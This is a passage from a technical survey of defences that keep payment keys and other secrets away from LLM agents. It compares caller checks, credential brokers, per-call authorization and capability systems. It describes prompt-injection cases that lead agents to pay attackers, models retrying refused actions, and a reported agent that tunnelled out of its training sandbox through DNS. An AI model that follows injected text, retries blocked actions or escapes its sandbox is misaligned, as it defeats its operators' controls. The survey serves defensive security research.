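For hostile code, the maintainers recommend using protections outside Java. Containers (packages that run a program separately from others on the same computer) and hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one computer) can restrict what a whole program can reach. Operating system features can do this too, such as Linux's seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the system. Mullan and Buckley say these tools can stop a program from sending data over the network, as the Security Manager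 could, but are more widely used and easier to learn than the Security Manager.

The two sides are partly talking about different problems. A container around an agent runtime can't distinguish the payment tool from model-written code if both run in the same process. To give them different rights, the operator has to move one to another process. That is often practical for model-written code, which is already a separate program, but much less so for the dozens of libraries inside an ordinary application, which call each other constantly. For those libraries, Firmstone is right that Java removed a protection without replacing it.

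Microsoft's .NET, the other major platform with stack inspection, has also dropped this kind of permission check. Mullan mentions this as a sign that the approach is falling out of favour across the industry, but doesn't discuss Microsoft's reasons, so the comparison does little to show which of Java's problems an agent runtime would share.

### Which reasons apply to an agent runtime

The Security Manager was hard to maintain mainly because Java's library is so large. An agent runtime that guards only `get_secret` has one check to review. The brittle permission model is also less of a problem there, because ordinary operations such as reading the clock aren't checked. A model-written program that never requests a secret needs no permissions, so the operator doesn't have to list what it does.

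But Java needed so many checks partly because a program can reach protected information in so many ways. The runtime's single check leaves most of them open, including reading any copy of the key in an environment variable. To block them inside the process, the runtime's developers would have to keep adding checks, as Java's developers did. If they run the model-written code in a separate process instead, the check adds little protection.

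Java's maintainers could treat hostile code inside the process as a fading threat because browsers had stopped downloading applets. Agents that execute model-written code have brought back a similar threat, sometimes with a new program at every step, so the disappearance of applets doesn't count against caller checks in agents. These agents need some kind of separation more than a typical Java server did in 2021, but that doesn't make stack inspection any better at providing it.

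Permissions would spread even in an agent runtime with just one guarded function, because every caller needs permission. Suppose the operator adds a library that retries failed tool calls. The runtime now calls this library, which calls the payment tool, and payments stop because the library's label lacks "pay". The operator can add "pay" to the label, but then the library can fetch the key itself. The operator can instead give the payment tool a grant, but then model-written code can use it to make payments. Java developers faced the same choice, and many gave permission to everything.

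Malicious data is a bigger problem for agents than it was for Java. A document can usually make a Java program do something harmful only if the program has a particular flaw. An agent reads documents to decide what to do, so an attacker may need only a convincing email, as in Case 1.

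## Caller checks still in use, and platforms that keep secrets outside the process

Elasticsearch, a search engine that organisations run on their own servers, was one of the few programs that came with a policy for Java's Security Manager. Its plugins run inside the server's process, so its developers needed a replacement for the old checks, and the developers of OpenSearch, which began as a copy of Elasticsearch, needed one too. Both projects now insert their own caller checks into sensitive methods of Java's library, but they examine different parts of the stack.

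### Elasticsearch looks for the nearest caller

Elasticsearch calls its permissions entitlements. According to Elastic's plugin guide, *Creating classic plugins*, an entitlement lets code in a particular Java module (a named group of packages) call a fixed set of library methods. Without the entitlement, the call fails. Plugin authors can request entitlements to connect to the network, listen for connections, manage threads, load native libraries, change system properties, and read or write particular files. Anyone who installs the plugin interactively sees a large warning about the extra entitlements and has to confirm them.

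One use the guide gives is limiting the damage from remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run code on the server. It warns that native code can alter Java itself or get around the file and network restrictions, so the scheme does little to constrain a plugin with the native-library entitlement.

When code calls a guarded method, Elasticsearch walks the stack to find the class that made the call, as rjernst (2025), one of its developers, explains in a bug fix. It doesn't intersect all the callers' permissions. In the guide's example, a plugin uses a client library to contact an outside service, and only the library gets the network entitlement, because its code opens the connection. Under Fournet and Gordon's rule, the plugin would need the permission too, or the library would need a grant.

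This avoids the spread of permissions that wore out Java's users, but it also lets any code that can call the client library use the library's network access. In the running example, the payment tool would get the payment key no matter which code had called it. Model-written code couldn't fetch the key directly, but it could pay anyone through the tool, just as if the tool's author had added a grant. Every other tool would behave the same way, and a reviewer would have no grants to search for.

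Finding even one caller has proved difficult. Java hides some frames from an ordinary stack walk, including those for method references (a shorthand for passing an existing method as a value). If a plugin passed a method reference to `doPrivileged`, the caller appeared to be Java's own library, so Elasticsearch allowed the call. Four of the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied relied on a similar mistake. A fix by rjernst includes the hidden frames and skips a short list of internal packages. A reviewer approved it as a short-term solution but was uneasy about whether the list was complete for every supported Java version.

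Elasticsearch has also mislabeled code. It assumed that any code in an unnamed module belonged to its performance-monitoring component, so scripts could in theory have had that component's entitlements until jdconrad (2025) fixed the hole. The first of the three questions about a caller check is whether the label on the code is right, and here it was wrong without any attack.

Elasticsearch's entitlement checks have also blocked legitimate operations. Version 8.18.0 blocked logins through LDAP, a standard protocol for looking up users, because the library that contacts the LDAP server lacked the network entitlement. Search Guard's *LDAP Authentication Broken in Elasticsearch 8.18.0* traces the error and lists the later releases that fixed it. A forum post, *Stable analysis plugin with native library fails entitlements in Elasticsearch 8.19.12*, describes a refusal that named a module in the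 error. When the plugin's developers gave that module the entitlement, Elasticsearch rejected the policy because no module of that name existed.

According to a reply in a thread started by eereiter, nobody can disable the entitlement checks, and outside plugins can't get the entitlement for creating class loaders. Withholding it makes sense because many of the Java exploits defined new classes with full permissions.

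The scheme protects secrets in files better than secrets in memory. Elasticsearch reserves certain files for its core code, and plugins can't read them. But the published list of entitlements has none for reading an environment variable or an object in memory. Once the server has loaded a key, its safety inside the process depends on Java's ordinary rules about private fields.

### OpenSearch keeps the stack walk and the grants

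OpenSearch replaced the Security Manager in version 3.0 because Java was about to disable it. The replacement is a Java agent, a component that Java loads with a program and that can rewrite the program's classes. It is unrelated to LLM agents. In their conference talk *Finding alternatives to security manager*, Kumar and Perkins (2025) explain that the Security Manager kept plugins away from files, network connections, environment variables and other system resources, and protected OpenSearch from flaws in the packages it depends on.

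The new Java agent at first checked too many stack frames. In *Limit stack walking in the java agent to frames before the call*, cwperks (April 2025) investigated why plugins suddenly needed extra permissions. In the test, a plugin tried to read a file. The agent refused because OpenSearch's own code, which had called the plugin and was therefore further down the stack, didn't have permission to read the file. Java's Security Manager would have stopped checking at a `doPrivileged` call in the plugin, but the agent continued past it.

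The maintainers disagreed about whether to give OpenSearch's core every permission that any plugin needed, which would make the core's label meaningless, or to change the agent so that it stopped at a grant. One maintainer objected that Java would eventually remove `doPrivileged`. Another warned against rebuilding the whole Security Manager piece by piece. By May the agent in version 3.0 was stopping at Java's grants, and *Create equivalents of JSM's AccessController in the java agent* (cwperks, 2025) proposed an OpenSearch version to use after Java's disappears. Its `doPrivileged` only runs the code it receives, but the agent stops walking the stack when it reaches that call.

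The discussion also covered an older safeguard, `SpecialPermission`. OpenSearch's predecessor once ran untrusted scripts in the server, and its developers worried that a script might reach library code containing a grant. They put a check before each grant so that a script anywhere on the stack would fail before the grant took effect. Banerjee and Naumann's `passwd` function follows the same pattern. The OpenSearch developers had not added the check consistently, and one of them called it a hack that "always confused everyone".

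cwperks noticed a separate gap. The agent checked a program that opened a file with one library method, but it didn't properly check another common way of reading files, because that one used a different method underneath. A check inserted into individual methods is only as good as the list of methods.

A proposal for Apache Solr, a third search engine, would adapt OpenSearch's agent to guard file access, network connections, server shutdown and the launching of other programs. janhoy, who submitted the code in May 2026, lists several families of file methods, including the lower-level one that OpenSearch's agent had missed. The first release would only log violations unless the operator chose to enforce the policy. This is a sensible way to introduce a check that might break plugins, but it blocks nothing until the operator turns enforcement on. The proposal rejects relying on operating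 system protections alone, on the grounds that they differ between systems and don't cover Windows or macOS.

### Recording what each package normally does

Elasticsearch's plugin authors write their policies by hand. Two research systems instead record what each package does during a trial run and then block anything not recorded, as Firmstone's tool did for the Security Manager.

*ZTDJAVA* (Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) presents a caller check for Java. Its prototype guards only four operations: reading a file, writing a file, connecting to the network and running a command. When code attempts one of these, the prototype uses class names to identify the packages on the call stack, and every one of those packages must have permission. A new thread inherits the restrictions of the thread that created it.

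The system has no grants. It distinguishes direct permissions from transitive ones, which let a package use a resource only through another package. In the running example, model-written code would then not need the full "pay" permission. With a transitive "pay", the code's own call to `get_secret` would fail, but it could still call the payment tool and choose the payee.

To check how much such a system could achieve, Amusuo and colleagues first examined a random sample of 118 serious flaws in popular Java libraries. They found that 46% could give an attacker access to files, the network or the command shell. For over half of these, denying the library that whole type of resource would be enough, because the library never needed it. The others required finer rules about particular files or addresses. The other 54% of the flaws, such as those that crash a server or bypass an application's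 own login rules, were outside the system's scope.

They then recreated 15 flaws in small test programs, and the prototype blocked all 15 exploits. They also added nine of the vulnerable libraries to real applications, where the recorded policies blocked the exploits too. One of the nine was the logging library Log4j, whose 2021 flaw an attacker could trigger by getting a server to log specially written text.

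That result qualifies Mullan and Buckley's argument that a stack check is badly suited to malicious data. A stack check can catch the Log4j attack, even though it arrives as data, because the attack makes a logging library run a command, which the library never normally does. The check can't catch Case 1, where an email leads the model to request a payment to a stranger, because the payment tool makes payments all the time. A policy that recorded each payee would refuse the stranger's account, but it would also refuse every new supplier.

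The checks slowed no application in the benchmark by more than 3%, whereas the Security Manager tripled the running time of the programming environment Eclipse. Amusuo and colleagues attribute the difference to checking far fewer operations, and to checking once per package instead of once per class. This supports Firmstone's view that the Security Manager was slow partly because of how it was implemented.

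The prototype doesn't track work passed between independent threads, so a queue can hide which package requested an operation. An attacker can also give a hostile package class names that match a trusted package's, so that it inherits the trusted package's permissions.

*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) does something similar for Go, a language common in server software, and puts the check in a better place. A program needs the operating system to open a file or a connection. GoLeash observes these requests from the Linux kernel and records the stack with each one. It skips Go's standard library and attributes the request to the nearest remaining package. The request must match an operation that this package performed in the trial run, as must the whole chain of packages that led to it.

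GoLeash matches the whole call chain, which guards against confused deputies. In one example, an application has one package that reads command lines and another that sends data. If an attacker takes over the first and has it call the second, GoLeash reports a violation because that chain was never recorded, even though the second package is allowed to send data.

To test this, the researchers wrote five kinds of malicious code based on real attacks, such as stealing configuration data and opening a remote command shell. They made 3,265 infected versions by inserting each kind into every active package of five large projects, including Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. GoLeash detected 98% of them. A policy for the whole process detected 32%, because most of what the malicious code did was normal for some other part of the program. Hiding the code behind techniques such as reflection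 made little difference on average, though for one project the detection rate fell to 77% when the malicious part was written in C. GoLeash increased the processor time for each request by 1.3% to 5.1%.

Neither study shows how often the systems refuse legitimate work. GoLeash had no false alarms, but Cesarano and colleagues point out that this was inevitable because they used the same workload to record and enforce the policies. Amusuo and colleagues also used the benchmark's own test cases for both recording and enforcement. An agent would be a hard test because a model can combine tools in ways nobody tried during recording.

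The comparison with process-wide policies is still useful for Case 4, where hostile code sits inside a trusted tool. If an invoice-formatting library the operator installed starts opening connections, GoLeash will probably detect it. But hostile code in the payment tool can send the key over the connections that tool normally uses. Cesarano and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that inspecting destinations and file paths would reduce it.

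Two further limits matter for secrets. Reading a variable in the process's own memory requires no request to the operating system, so GoLeash can't observe a package copying a key, only what it does afterwards. It also collects events asynchronously and responds by logging them or terminating the process, so a short message containing the key may leave before the process stops. (The threat model allows attackers to use C and assembly code but assumes they can't falsify the stack, which such code can in principle overwrite.)

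The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Which callers count | Where the policy comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticsearch entitlements | The nearest caller outside Java's internals | The plugin's author, with the installer's confirmation |
| OpenSearch agent | Every caller back to the newest grant | Policy files for the core and its plugins |
| ZTD-Java | Every package on the stack, and on the parent thread's | A trial run |
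| GoLeash | The nearest package, plus the exact chain leading to it | A trial run |

The caller checks still in use limit what known packages can do after something goes wrong. None was designed for code that arrives while the program is running and changes at every step. They guard operations such as opening a connection, so a function like `get_secret` would need its own check.

### Caller fields and context in agent products

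Agent products rarely check the call stack. The closest equivalent is the `allowed_callers` setting in Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, a feature that lets a Claude model write programs that call the developer's tools. For each tool, the developer can allow direct calls from the model, calls from programs in Anthropic's code-execution container, or both.

When a program in the container calls a tool, the program pauses and the developer's runtime receives a tool request. A field in the request identifies the caller as code execution. The runtime runs the tool with its own credentials and sends back the result, which goes to the program and doesn't have to enter the model's context.

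Anthropic's documentation recommends choosing one kind of caller for each tool because this gives the model clearer guidance on how to use it. This advice is about performance and gives an operator no reason to treat the setting as a security boundary. Both kinds of caller act for the same model. If injected text persuades the model to pay a stranger, the model can request the payment directly or write a program that requests it.

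The caller field has some use for security. A runtime could refuse payments that come from programs, so that a faulty loop can't pay the same invoice fifty times. The model would still supply the payee and the amount. The key is kept from the model's program because the program runs in a container and the key stays with the developer's runtime, not because of the caller field.

Other products carry information about a request in a context variable or object, but don't use it to check which code is calling. Vercel's library chooses a tool's values when it starts the tool. The context variables in the Model Context Protocol's Python kit and FastMCP identify a user, so they can't distinguish the payment tool from model-written code running for the same user.

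Much of the interest in these variables comes from tracing, which records the steps of a request so that developers can find faults. Kludex's change to the Model Context Protocol kit was mainly for tracing. Mistakes matter less in tracing than in enforcement. If a variable disappears, a trace has a gap in its log, but a caller check that relies on the variable may release a key to the wrong code. An operator should therefore check who can write to a tracing variable before reusing it as a permission.

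### One request through a broker

A credential broker, like the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, keeps the key outside the agent's environment, so it doesn't need to know which function made a call. Suppose a model-written program in a sandbox wants to pay an invoice:

1. The program prepares a request to the payment service with the payee and the amount. It has no key, so it leaves out the authorization header.
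2. The sandbox's network rules send the request to the broker, which runs as a separate program outside the sandbox. The rules block every other way out.
3. The broker compares the destination with its list of approved services. A stricter broker also checks the type of request, the payee and the amount.
4. The broker adds the payment key and forwards the request over its own connection.
5. The payment service accepts the key and makes the payment. The broker passes the reply back to the program.

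The program can't find the key by searching its own memory, stack or environment variables, because the key was never there. In Case 2, model-written code has no `get_secret` to call. An attacker who used the Python or JavaScript sandbox escapes would still be confined to the process, and would need a second flaw in the operating system's isolation or in the broker.

The broker must read a request to change it. Web traffic is normally encrypted between the program and the service, so either the program sends the broker an unencrypted request, or the sandbox trusts a certificate that lets the broker decrypt the traffic. The broker can then read everything that passes through it, which makes it the component an operator most needs to protect.

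In Cloudflare's design, the model's program runs in an isolate (a confined environment with its own memory), and the host supplies a function that replaces the broker and attaches the token. This function can be as narrow as needed. For example, the host can limit the program to one action by supplying a `payInvoice` function instead of a general request function, which would let the program do everything the token allows at that service.

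A broker still has to identify the caller, but it does so by connection. It may identify sandbox 12 as the source of a request, but it can't determine whether the payment tool or the model's program inside that sandbox sent it. If the two need different rights, the operator has to put them in different sandboxes or give them different routes to the broker.

### Using a key without reading it

Code that can use a key without reading it can still make any request that both the broker and the service allow, which may include paying the wrong account or deleting records. To prevent this, the operator has to get a key with fewer rights from the service or write rules for the broker.

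Replies can also expose private data. If a program is allowed to list past payments, the broker sends it the customers' names and account numbers as it would any other reply. If the program can also reach an approved service that accepts text from anyone, such as a public code repository, it can publish the data there, even though each destination may look reasonable on its own.

Some services can expose keys in their replies. If an approved address returns a copy of the request's headers, as some debugging pages do, the reply will contain the key that the broker added. A service may also let a client with a valid key create another, which the program could read in the reply and use later from elsewhere. The broker therefore has to block such addresses or remove credentials from replies before passing them on.

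A broker lets the operator control when and where a key is used. A program that has access only to the broker must send every request through it, and the operator can log those requests, limit the number of payments per hour, or cut off the connection. If the program steals the key itself, it can use it from any computer until somebody notices and cancels the key.

This also helps in Case 4, where a caller check does very little. If the marketplace payment tool also runs in a sandbox behind the broker, any extra code its author added has no key to copy. That code can still send the broker a request to pay the author, which will go through unless the broker checks the payee.

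## Experiments on agents: what stopped unauthorized calls and what did not

No published experiment appears to test either stack inspection or a permission check that reads a context variable as a defence for an LLM agent. So nobody has measured how often a caller check keeps a payment key from a model that is trying to get it.

To measure how well a call-stack check protects a secret key, researchers would need an agent that runs model-written code in its own process. They would inject text and compare runs with and without the check, counting every route to the key. They would also have to count the legitimate tasks the check broke.

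The existing experiments test methods other than call-stack checks for deciding whether an agent's action may go ahead. They show how often models attempt unauthorized actions, what models do after a refusal, and how much a defence reduces the useful work an agent completes.

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents RAC, a system that resembles history-based access control. RAC starts each session with the permissions the user granted. Each accepted tool call can keep or narrow those permissions, and a blocked call can't support later ones. In the paper's example, a user asks for free meeting slots, and the agent reads the calendar and then tries to search the user's email. RAC blocks the search because the session covers only the calendar, even though the agent's account has access to the email.

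RAC blocked all 1,008 test workflows that it should have blocked, while the best simpler method missed 509. The researchers built those workflows around the violations RAC looks for, so this result mainly confirms that the program applies its own rules correctly. On plans generated by a language model, RAC caught 92.8% of violations and the simpler method caught 68.8%. Like history-based control, RAC can refuse harmless work, such as summarizing two reports that the user has separately authorized. Its history consists of tool calls, so the results don't show what would happen with model-written code running inside the process.

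### The same payout, allowed and then denied

In Case 1, an email leads the model to pay the wrong account through a trusted tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of common agent software to see whether it would stop such a payment. The audit covered LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe.

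LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't check argument values against a policy by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by the name the model gave and run it with the model's arguments. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not whether it belongs to an attacker. Stripe's toolkit lets the operator limit which actions are available and what the API key can do, but it passes on the amount and customer the model supplied. Operators can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may have others that the audit couldn't examine.

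Mellafe Zuvic calls the existing controls "capability gating", because they determine which tools the model can use. (These capabilities are unrelated to Hardy's unforgeable references.) The proposed addition, ScopeGate, is a form of per-call authorization. It receives each tool call before the tool runs and applies these rules:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account, must have an approved value.
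3. The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. The runtime must supply an identifier that prevents the same payment from going through twice, if the policy requires one.
5. ScopeGate denies everything else, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from the model's output.

The main demonstration uses a fictional shop and a fixed request to change its payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal code makes the change. ScopeGate denies the same request because the only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. A stack check would treat the two accounts alike.

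The other tests were small. Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 disguised or malformed requests, using tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized requests. Of the other 11 requests, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

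One person designed all these tests, and no real money was at stake. Comparing an account with a short list is a simple job for a program, so a low failure rate is unsurprising. Keeping the list accurate would be harder in a business that regularly gets new suppliers.

The study gives better evidence that models make such requests. When the injected text looked like a routine finance update, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air both attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. In a separate comparison of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%.

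*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a more flexible kind of per-call authorization, which can let a single validated value from untrusted text reach a particular argument. For example, an operator might accept an account number from an invoice if it matches the supplier's record. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorized argument, effect or call got through, and the agent safely completed the task in 231 of them.

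Researchers have tested most defences of this kind only against attacks prepared in advance. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that such tests can be misleading. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise or resist injected text, mostly looked strong until attackers tailored attacks to them. Most of those tailored attacks succeeded over 90% of the time.

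Narisetty and colleagues ran a tailored attack against Progent, which checks tool calls against rules about tools and arguments. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The tailored attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one attack template.

According to *guardscope* (2026), most access-control systems for agents make their decisions inside the agent's own process. ScopeGate's tests used this arrangement too. It is reasonable if the model only fills in arguments, but model-written code in the same process might replace or bypass the check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, which reduced attackers' success from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. That result assumes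 that nobody has compromised the enforcement software, which an operator can't assume in Case 2.

### Checking which agent made the request

CapScope, the coding system in *Authority Is Not a String*, comes closest to a caller check. It divides a repair among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again. CapScope keeps a separate list of permissions for each agent and checks every tool call against the calling agent's list, so it can allow the patcher to make an edit that it would refuse to the runner. Unlike stack inspection, which assigns permissions to functions, CapScope assigns them to an agent's whole session.

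The researchers used the model Qwen3.5-flash to fix bugs in five small Python projects. They planted instructions in a README, a source comment, a skill file, the tests' output or AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the agent loads automatically. The instructions asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running a script from the project. There were 75 runs under each of four arrangements:

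| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| A separate list for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The last two rows are the best available evidence that knowing which component is making a call helps stop unauthorized ones. A shared policy has to allow source edits because the patcher needs them, so the runner can also edit source after reading a poisoned test result. Giving the patcher and runner separate permission lists prevented most of these attacks without reducing the number of repairs, although the runs took longer.

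This works because one agent reads the untrusted text and another holds the permission. In Case 1, the same agent reads the email and requests the payment, so CapScope would allow the payment. The operator could give the two jobs to different agents, but the agent that reads the email would still have to send the paying agent an account number. The paying agent's list of permissions doesn't show whether that number is genuine.

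A model may keep trying after a refusal. In CapScope's logs, the model requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs with separate lists, and in 27 of those it made repeated attempts. A model that `get_secret` has refused might also keep trying.

Of the seven runs counted as failed repairs, three had fixed the bug but ran out of time. In two, the initial policy left out a permission the patcher needed. In the other two, the runner proposed the right edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher.

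CapScope isn't designed to keep secrets. Search commands such as `grep` can read files outside an agent's permitted folders, and running the tests also runs the project's own code. An operator who wants to protect a key needs a sandbox as well.

### Programs that can use only what they hold

CapScope calls its permissions "capabilities", but the model still names a file and the host looks up whether the agent may use it. In Hardy's sense, a capability is a reference that code must hold before it can request anything from a resource. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea in TACIT, where the agent writes its actions as Scala 3 programs and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

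Any code can call `get_secret`, so the runtime has to identify the caller. In TACIT, a program reads files through a file-system object that the library gives it. Code without this object has no way to write the request, so the runtime doesn't need to identify the caller. This works only if code can't get the object any other way. Java's restricted classes didn't meet this condition, partly because of reflection. TACIT forbids reflection in the agent's programs, along with unchecked type conversions and library functions that could bypass the capabilities.

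The compiler also tracks capabilities inside other values. For example, if a program gets temporary access to a folder and tries to return a closure that will read `secret.txt` later, the compiler rejects the program. The closure's type records that it uses the file-system object, and nothing that uses that object may outlast the temporary access. The `fileHandler` attack on stack inspection used this kind of closure.

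TACIT puts secrets in a container called `Classified`. A program can apply a function to the contents only if the function's type shows that it uses no capabilities, so the function can't save the secret to a file or send it anywhere. The result stays in the container. If the program prints it, the agent gets asterisks while the user sees the real text.

TACIT can handle the callback in Case 3 because a receipt formatter whose type allows no capabilities couldn't leak the payment key. But an account number is ordinary text with no capabilities to track, so the compiler would let the program return it.

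The main experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 a software project with a folder of secrets. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected texts, and added 11 tasks in which the user tried to extract the secrets. Each model ran all 131 trials once with the container and once without it. No secret appeared in the output with the container. Without it, secrets leaked in 2 trials with Sonnet and 11 with MiniMax.

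The injected texts were weak attacks on these models. Without the container, none of the 120 trials with injected text caused a leak from Sonnet, and only three did from MiniMax. The experiment therefore had few leaks for TACIT to prevent. A better reason to trust TACIT is that its type rules apply to every program that compiles, including ones nobody tested. This depends on the compiler and TACIT's library being correct.

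TACIT didn't make the agents much less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of tasks with the container and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artifact of the experiment, since the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user. In simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked every injection but one, and agents were about as useful as with CaMeL.

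TACIT doesn't control programs outside Scala, so its type rules don't apply to what a shell command does. If an agent can run shell commands, operators have to limit which ones it can run and should add a sandbox. A program could also leak a little information through its running time.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which the agent's program must pass type checking together with the developer's code. One of its three case studies uses types to track where data came from. A payment tool could use these types to reject an account number from an untrusted source, which file and network capabilities alone don't do.

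### A virtual machine with controlled exits

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent job in a small virtual machine with no network card. The agent can reach the outside world only through host-controlled channels, which carry commands, connections and finished work. A separate program called a signer, which the agent can't reach, approves or refuses each command, connection and changed file and keeps a signed record.

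The system includes a credential broker. The agent's program has only a placeholder for each key. The host replaces the placeholder with the real key only in one header on requests to one service. If a program puts the placeholder in a different header, the host blocks the request. The host also removes the key from replies.

Closing every way out of a sandbox takes more than blocking unwanted connections. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox whose network filter didn't cover DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The agent tunnelled through DNS to reach an outside chatbot. In Tracekit Box, the host looks up all addresses, so the agent can't send DNS queries.

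All 13 scripted tests passed. In one test, the service received the real key while the virtual machine contained only the placeholder. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, and found nine flaws that are now fixed. One flaw could have sent a real key to the wrong website while the record showed the approved one. A flaw in the broker can therefore expose a key even though the agent never holds it.

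Nobody has yet told a capable agent to escape Tracekit Box, so the tests cover only the escape routes Ghosh thought of. Similarly, Kenney and colleagues tested a credential vault by checking whether keys were present, but didn't try to extract any.

Like other credential brokers, Tracekit Box handles Case 2 but not Case 1, because it doesn't check what the agent asks an approved service to do.

### Checking what a tool does

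In Case 4, hostile code sits inside a tool that the operator installed and trusted. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging tools by their effects, such as writing files or sending data, because a tool's description may be wrong. The paper's software analyses a tool's source code in advance and lists its possible effects. The analysis can't predict which file a tool will write to in a particular call, so the tool's developer also wraps each operation in a small sandbox that enforces the rules for that call. The software then checks that the developer hasn't missed any operations.

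In one example, a tool that writes files also sends usage statistics over the network, though its description doesn't mention this. The analysis finds the network access, and a policy for confidential code then blocks the tool.

The researchers tested three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Their combined method made the right decision in all six tests, and code analysis alone did so in five. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools was right in three, no better than no protection. This was a preliminary test that replayed recorded sessions, worked only on tools written in Rust, and assumed that someone had already supplied the right policy. The method is also meant mainly to guard against careless developers. A payment tool needs network access anyway, so its list of effects might look the same with or without code that steals the key.

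*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead checks the requests that a tool makes to the operating system while it runs. A language model judges whether each request is safe and necessary for the user's task, unless a fixed rule or an earlier decision already covers it. In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system password file. An older defence that monitored events detected this and stopped the tool only after the file was gone, and GoLeash could be too late in the same way. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion.

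AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, but each task took 47 seconds longer on average. Some attacks still succeeded partly because the decision depends on a language model's judgement.

### Hostile code with a valid signature

A digital signature can confirm that a tool really came from its publisher. It can't confirm that the tool is honest, because the publisher's signature covers any hidden code too. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, demonstrate this with a tool that sends documents to an online text-recognition service:

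1. The tool processes a confidential salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy in memory.
2. Later, the agent asks the tool to process an invoice, which the text-recognition service is allowed to see.
3. The tool's hidden code adds the salary sheet to the invoice request, and the service receives both.

Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and network destinations a tool can use, missed this leak in every trial under all seven configurations, because the signature is valid, the service is approved and the tool returns the correct text. Its stronger configurations did block a direct transfer to an unapproved server. Of 91 other hostile tools generated for the study, a list of approved destinations would stop the 71 that contacted an attacker's server but not the 20 that sent data to an approved one.

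Stack inspection would fail in Case 4 for a similar reason, because the payment tool needs "pay" for its ordinary work. The label correctly identifies the code's origin, so better provenance records wouldn't help. A context variable that holds the current tool's name has the same problem, as does any other check that treats a trusted origin as evidence of good behaviour.

Labels on data can fail too. Aun and colleagues tested CaMeL with a tool that stored a private email and returned its text during a later call. CaMeL labelled that text as public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. This leak could happen only because the operator had declared that the tool had no side effects, and CaMeL does not check that declaration.

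ZTD-Java or GoLeash might still catch hostile code in a library that the tool uses. Aun and colleagues included one attack through a library but didn't test this kind of check against it.

Finding hidden code in advance is unreliable. After the researchers disguised the code in 52 hostile releases, a code scan flagged only one release. Trial runs with decoy data flagged 28.

Aun and colleagues instead limit the data that the tool's code receives. They keep a copy of the tool running that has never held user data. For each call, they make temporary copies of it and give each one only the documents that its destination may see. A trusted program outside the tool sends the requests, and the temporary copies are then deleted. In the example, the copy that contacts the text-recognition service never receives the salary sheet, so it can't leak the sheet.

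They ran 51 attacks three times each against increasingly strict defences:

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
| --- | --- |
| Signature check | 114 |
| Also labels on the tool's replies | 108 |
| Also limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| Also a new process for each call | 15 |
| Separate copies with limited data | 0 |

The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and detected leaks by searching for hidden markers, so they could have missed an attack that disguised the markers well enough. The defense interfered little with normal use. An agent using Qwen3-32B completed all seven of its test tasks, and calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

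For the payment tool in Case 4, this method would stop hidden code from sending the key to its author's server. But the copy that contacts the payment service would have the key, unless a broker added it later. The hidden code could put the key in the note on a payment to its author, because the payment service is allowed to see the key. It could also change the payee. The study explicitly leaves out harmful commands to approved services.

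ScopeGate checks the arguments before the tool runs, so it wouldn't catch a hostile tool that changes the payee afterwards. A broker that checks the payee could catch the change.

### The designs compared

None of these experiments used the payment agent from the running example, so the cases in the table are inferred from how each design works.

| Design | What it checks | Cases addressed | Result | Main limit |
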